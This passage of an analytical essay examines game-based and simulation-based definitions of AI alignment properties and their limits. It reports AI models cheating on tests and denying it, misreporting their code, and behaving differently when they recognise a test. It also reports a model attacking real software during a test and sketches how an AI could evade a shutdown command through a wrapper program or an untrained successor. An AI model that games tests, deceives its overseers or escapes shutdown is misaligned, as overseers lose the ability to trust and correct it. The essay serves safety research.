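| Honesty | A trusted party reports the truth, or what the system believes | The system asserts something that its own records contradict |
| Openness to correction | A switch outside the AI's reach stops it and everything it started | The AI acts after a stop command, or prevents one |

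### Injected instructions

The simulation-based draft works well if the permitted influence is narrow. The earlier assistant that arranges a meeting from an email is an example. One language model, the reader, receives only the email and outputs a date. Ordinary code checks that the output is a date and passes it to a second model, the planner, which never sees the email. In the ideal system there is no email, and the attacker picks a date.

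The simulator is the reader, which runs on whatever email the real attacker wrote and submits the resulting date. The planner receives dates with the same distribution in both systems, so no environment can distinguish the systems. The proof needs no assumptions about how either model behaves. It guarantees that the sender controls only the date, though the date may be wrong.

The proof fails if the reader can also see the user's diary. An attacker could ask by email for "the day after the user's hospital appointment", and an ideal attacker who can't read the diary can't submit a single date that always matches. The same flaw allows a bid of "Alice's bid plus one".

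Broader tasks are harder to specify. Villa and colleagues describe an agent that a user has asked to summarise unread emails. The agent writes a short program that fetches the emails and passes them to a second run of the model, in the same prompt as an instruction to summarise them. A game can count any action other than returning a summary as a win for the attacker, and a program can check for such actions. But a program can't easily check whether the summary repeats a lie planted in an email.

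If the user says "deal with my inbox", even the list of forbidden actions is unclear. A landlord's email asking the user to confirm a plumber's visit is an instruction from an outsider, but following it may be what the user wants. The ideal system would have to separate such requests from malicious ones, so specifying it requires the same judgement that the definition was supposed to supply.

### Confidential data

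Confidentiality is the easiest of the five properties to define. The attacker's guess about the secret is either right or wrong, so nobody has to judge what a reply means.

Suppose an agent may tell strangers when its user is free but nothing else about the user's diary. In the game, the attacker submits two diaries with the same free hours. The challenger gives one to the agent, and the attacker questions the agent and guesses which one it was given. In the ideal system, a simulator that knows only the free hours has to answer the attacker's questions.

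These two definitions agree. The simulator takes the list of free hours, writes a dummy diary that marks all other slots "busy", and runs the agent on it. An attacker who could distinguish the result from the real agent's could win the game by submitting the real diary and the dummy one. The argument works because anyone can construct a diary from a list of free hours, whereas nobody could construct x from π(x) for the one-way permutation that broke the functional encryption game.

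It is hard to decide what the agent may reveal. An agent that books a cardiology appointment has to disclose something about its user's heart. Villa and colleagues point out that somebody must first identify which information is confidential, and that this is a classification problem for an AI system. A classification error changes the ideal system, so the proof would show that the wrong facts are kept confidential.

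A designer can also remove the private details from the diary before the model sees it. That gives a guarantee against every attacker, but the agent can no longer tell a hospital appointment from a haircut when deciding which one to move.

### Harmlessness

If the ideal functionality is an adviser who refuses harmful requests, someone still has to program which requests it refuses. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) similarly defines an aligned system as one that processes acceptable prompts and blocks undesirable ones, and concedes that no universal definition of good and bad behaviour exists. Shafi Goldwasser, who helped to found both styles of definition, raises the same problem in Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025), saying that she doesn't know what "aligning with human values" means because human values seem to be a moving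 target.

A definition could avoid specifying the adviser by requiring that harm be no more likely with the AI than without it. But such a definition doesn't compose, because systems that each satisfy it can together make harm more likely. Suppose ten companies each offer a model that explains the same attack. Removing any one model wouldn't make the attack any harder, so each passes the test, even though the attack would be much harder if all ten refused.

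Harm also depends on who receives the answer. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) models a contest between an attacker and a defender in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Both have limited computing power but can take advice from an AI with unlimited computing power. For example, suppose a guard can watch only one of two buildings. A burglary causes a loss of 3 at the first building and 1 at the second, but no loss if the guard is there. The guard does best by watching the first building three-quarters of the time, which makes the expected loss 0.75 wherever the burglar goes. The burglar does best by choosing the first building a quarter of the time.

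With thousands of buildings, the burglar's difficulty is working out which ones are worth attacking. The guard's best schedule reveals them, because they are the buildings with the highest expected loss. The burglar then only has to solve a system of linear equations. The paper proves that for almost all such contests, the problem of finding the attacker's best strategy from the defender's is in a class called DET, whose problems are roughly as hard as computing a determinant. Finding the value of a contest from scratch can be as hard as evaluating an arbitrary logical circuit.

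An ordinary computer can do either calculation in polynomial time, so the result matters most for an attacker with very limited computing power. It still shows why a winning condition based only on the answer can fail, since the same schedule protects the buildings if only the guard reads it but helps the burglar if it leaks.

Narrower harms are easier to handle. For example, a challenger can check whether a model's code breaks into a particular test server. Changing the goal can also narrow the task. Barak (2025) argues in *Six thoughts on AI safety* that alignment should aim at compliance instead of human values. A challenger can check whether a model follows a written rule such as "never send money without approval", though people can still disagree about whether the rule is good.

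### Honesty

Games suit honesty when the challenger already has a record of the truth. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five frontier models cheated in cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), and most would not admit it when asked. A log of what the model did is enough for the challenger to decide whether its denial was false.

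Even then, someone may have to read the record closely. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes tests of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in which a grading program marked some solutions as cheating. The model had claimed to use slightly different numbers from those in its code, and the difference materially changed what the code did. Its explanations were so plausible that peralice first suspected bugs in the grader.

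An ideal system for honesty is harder to write. If the trusted party always reports the truth, the definition counts an honest mistake as a failure. If the trusted party reports what the AI believes, we would have to specify how to read beliefs from a network, which is most of the original problem.

Interactive proofs avoid the question of belief. The AI has to convince a much weaker checker that a statement is true, and it wins if the checker accepts a false one. The checker doesn't need to know the answer in advance. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) proposes such proofs as an alternative to debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge. It represents a question as a circuit of logical operations that can also query an oracle, which could be a person answering yes-or-no questions.

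People make mistakes, so the paper considers robust circuits, whose output stays the same if a small fraction of the oracle's answers are wrong. Suppose a person reads 10,000 complaints one at a time to decide whether most concern late deliveries. 100 wrong answers can't change the result if the true count is 7,000, but they can if it is 5,020.

In *Theory and AI Alignment*, Aaronson describes his hope that results such as IP = PSPACE might help a weak checker force a powerful AI to tell the truth. That theorem gives an interactive proof for any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. But the statement to be proved must be mathematical, and Aaronson suggests that formalising "this AI will be nice and will do what I want" may be "90% of the problem".

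A model's answers about its values are also weak evidence of its conduct. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied an incident in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people's software supply chain during a cybersecurity test. In replications, the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. An honesty game built only from questions would not detect this mismatch.

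### Openness to correction

A switch that stops the AI seems easy to specify. The functionality passes the AI's actions to the outside world until the operator gives a stop command, then blocks all later ones. Ordinary code can enforce this if every action goes through the switch.

Aaronson instead considers a switch inside the model. Developers could train the model to shut down when it receives a secret phrase, hidden so well that the model couldn't find it by examining its own weights. In a 2022 paper, Goldwasser and others argued that this kind of hiding is possible for some classes of model under standard hardness assumptions, though Aaronson notes that other researchers have since found technical problems with their argument.

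Even if the phrase is hidden, the AI could get around it by putting itself inside a program that replaces anything resembling a shutdown command, or by training a second AI with the same goals and no secret phrase. Aaronson leaves open the problem of defining a shutdown command that a model can't remove, or can remove only by giving up capabilities that serve its goals.

Writing such a definition as a game shows what it would have to specify. The challenger plants a random phrase and gives the AI access to its own weights. The AI produces a successor and wins if the successor ignores the phrase but scores at least 95% as well on a fixed set of tasks. An AI with enough time could win by training the successor from scratch, so the game must limit computing power. The AI might also win with very little computation by using the wrapper program, in which case no phrase of this kind meets the definition.

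It is also unclear what the stop command should cover. If it must end every program the AI wrote, a spreadsheet macro that keeps running counts as a failure. But a command that only has to end copies of the AI's weights would succeed even if the newly trained successor kept running.

An agent can also influence the operator's decision to stop it. By reporting "all tests passed", it gives the operator a reason to let it continue. This is ordinary good work if the report is true, but a false report has the same effect as disabling the off switch. Any full definition of openness to correction therefore includes part of the definition of honesty.

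### From a game to a benchmark

A game-based definition covers every efficient attacker, while a benchmark runs a limited number of attacks and counts the failures. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each use. It passes 1,000 independent trials with probability (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which drops to 5% when p is about 0.003. If testers see no failures in 1,000 trials, the 95% upper bound on p is about 0.3%, which allows about 3,000 failures in a million uses. Lowering the bound to one in a million would require about three million trials without a failure.

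Tests of confidentiality give even less information, because an attacker that guesses at random is right half the time. If the attacker is right in 500 of 1,000 rounds, its true success rate could still be around 53%.

These bounds also assume that users' requests resemble the test requests. Suppose that one prompt in a billion makes a model misbehave every time. A random sample of 1,000 prompts has about a one-in-a-million chance of including it, but an attacker who has found it succeeds at every attempt. *Learning Theory*, part of AISI's research agenda, also warns that a model can do well on its training objective and still act unsafely when its inputs change or an adversary supplies a worst-case prompt.

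Researchers at the Alignment Research Center hope to estimate failure rates from a model's structure instead of relying on samples alone. They would detect structure as the model acquires it during training and use it to improve their estimate. This might reveal rare failures that sampling would miss. But the method also takes a description of the likely inputs, so it estimates the failure rate for those inputs. It doesn't cover an attacker who can choose any input.

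### When the challenger doesn't resemble deployment

If no efficient program can tell a test from real use with an advantage above ε, then the rate of any failure that an efficient program can detect differs by at most ε between the two. Otherwise, a program could run the model, output 1 if it failed, and tell the two apart with an advantage above ε. For example, if the failure rate is at most 0.3% in tests and ε is 1%, the rate in real use is at most 1.3%.

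Hsu and Arnesen note in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026) that current models often recognise tests. This weakens the premise that the challenger resembles deployment. If a model can nearly always tell a test from real use, ε is close to 1 and the bound is useless.

Testers could instead ask whether the model behaves the same way when it knows it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) calls this property evaluation invariance. Anthropic asks for it in the published constitution for its models, but cheema objects that the company's report on Claude Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of how much awareness of testing changes the model's behaviour.

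In a quick experiment that peralice calls very tentative, adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark cut Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, but cut the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. A test that Fable 5.2 recognises as a test could therefore make it look safer than it is.

At OpenAI, Hsu and Arnesen found the opposite. They compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but naming the test's objective shifted success rates substantially, in opposite directions for the correct objective and an incorrect one.

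Testers therefore can't correct for the gap by always assuming that models behave better under observation. They also can't dismiss bad behaviour just because a model thought the setting was artificial. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

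### Testing the training process

Adam Kalai, a safety researcher at OpenAI, proposes in *Evaluating Alignment Processes Rather than Models* (2025) that the challenger test the code that trains and aligns a model, instead of one finished model. Researchers would build many artificial worlds, each with its own synthetic training data and simulated inhabitants. They would run the whole training process in each world, release the resulting AI there, and observe what happens.

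Kalai's proposal uses "simulated" in its everyday sense. It has no ideal system or cryptographic simulator, and each simulated world is closer to a game. A short program decides whether the AI has failed, for example by taking control or by helping someone to kill everybody. Researchers can also let events run to the end, which they can't safely do in reality. Failure could also mean that a world turns out worse with the AI than without it, as in the second draft definition of harmlessness.

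The guarantee is statistical. Suppose researchers draw the worlds independently from some distribution, and the training process fails in a fraction ε of that distribution. It passes in n worlds with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. The calculation is the same as for benchmarks, but each trial is now a complete training run:

| Worlds tested without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
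| 10 | about 26% |
| 100 | about 3% |
| 1,000 | about 0.3% |

Kalai acknowledges that the process would be expensive and still needs to be made more efficient. The deeper problem is that the real world has to be a plausible draw from the distribution, because it is the world people care about. He thinks a broad range of worlds is more likely to reveal problems than one attempt at an accurate copy, much as a drug that works in many people, or even animals, is more likely to work in the next patient. The worlds might still be too simple, or the failure criteria too strict, and people would have to agree to adopt the method.

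Another problem, which Kalai's talk doesn't cover, is that the training code may come to fit the worlds if developers see a failure, adjust the code and run it again in the same ones. The bound then no longer applies until they draw new worlds. However, an AI trained entirely inside one of these worlds has never seen data from outside it, so it has less evidence for judging whether its surroundings are artificial than a model trained on the internet. Kalai's method may therefore suffer less from models that recognise tests.

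### The dispute over formal definitions

The case for defining alignment formally starts from the limits of testing. Aaronson describes progress in alignment research as almost entirely empirical, and he fears that methods known only to work in practice will stop working against a superintelligence, a system far more capable than people. A test that only samples behaviour can't distinguish a model that will keep behaving well from one that is waiting until after its release to misbehave.

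The researcher Vanessa Kosoy starts from the definition, an approach that *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* calls "desiderata-first". Researchers first find properties that would make a general AI safe, then look for algorithms that provably have them. Goldreich recommends the same order for cryptography. The alternative is to start from an algorithm, look for ways it could fail and try to fix them, though the article argues that the two approaches are less different than they seem.

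The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) supports proofs but warns against expecting too much of them. MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* uses the example of Rabin's encryption scheme. In 1979 Rabin proved that breaking the scheme was as hard as factoring a large number. Rivest soon pointed out that an attacker who could trick the user into decrypting a chosen ciphertext could break it much more easily. MIRI expects "friendliness" to be harder to specify than security because specifying it requires a lot of philosophy, which people are notoriously bad at.

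MIRI still holds that a general AI built without a proof definitely won't work. Cryptography doesn't support such a strong claim. Nobody has proved that AES is secure, and people rely on it because years of attacks have failed. But AES is a small, fixed algorithm that outsiders can study for decades, so its record is weak evidence about whether the same approach would work for an AI system that changes every few months.

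Some critics argue that the guarantees are impossible in principle. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* derives limits by extending Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which says that any consistent system of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) classifies how hard it is to decide whether a program is safe. A finite run reveals any forbidden operation that a program performs. But for any question of the form "does this search ever succeed?", one can write a program that performs the operation exactly when the answer is yes. No algorithm can answer all such questions, so none can correctly judge every program.

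These theorems concern methods that must handle every program. A designer can choose a program that is easy to check and reject the rest, including some safe ones. Kanniwadi and Myers's type system works this way. In the discussion under *Assurance Requires Formal Proofs, Which Are Provably Impossible*, one participant expects proven-correct software to be considerably easier than many other parts of alignment. The other agrees that software could have many of the desired security properties, but maintains that some proofs are impossible.

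The remaining objection, that nobody knows what to prove, is serious for harmlessness, but it isn't a reason to stop writing definitions. Rogaway observed that writing down a definition has often exposed flaws in existing cryptographic protocols. Drafting a definition of a shutdown command is useful in the same way, because the writer has to decide, before an AI system produces a newly trained successor, whether the command covers it.
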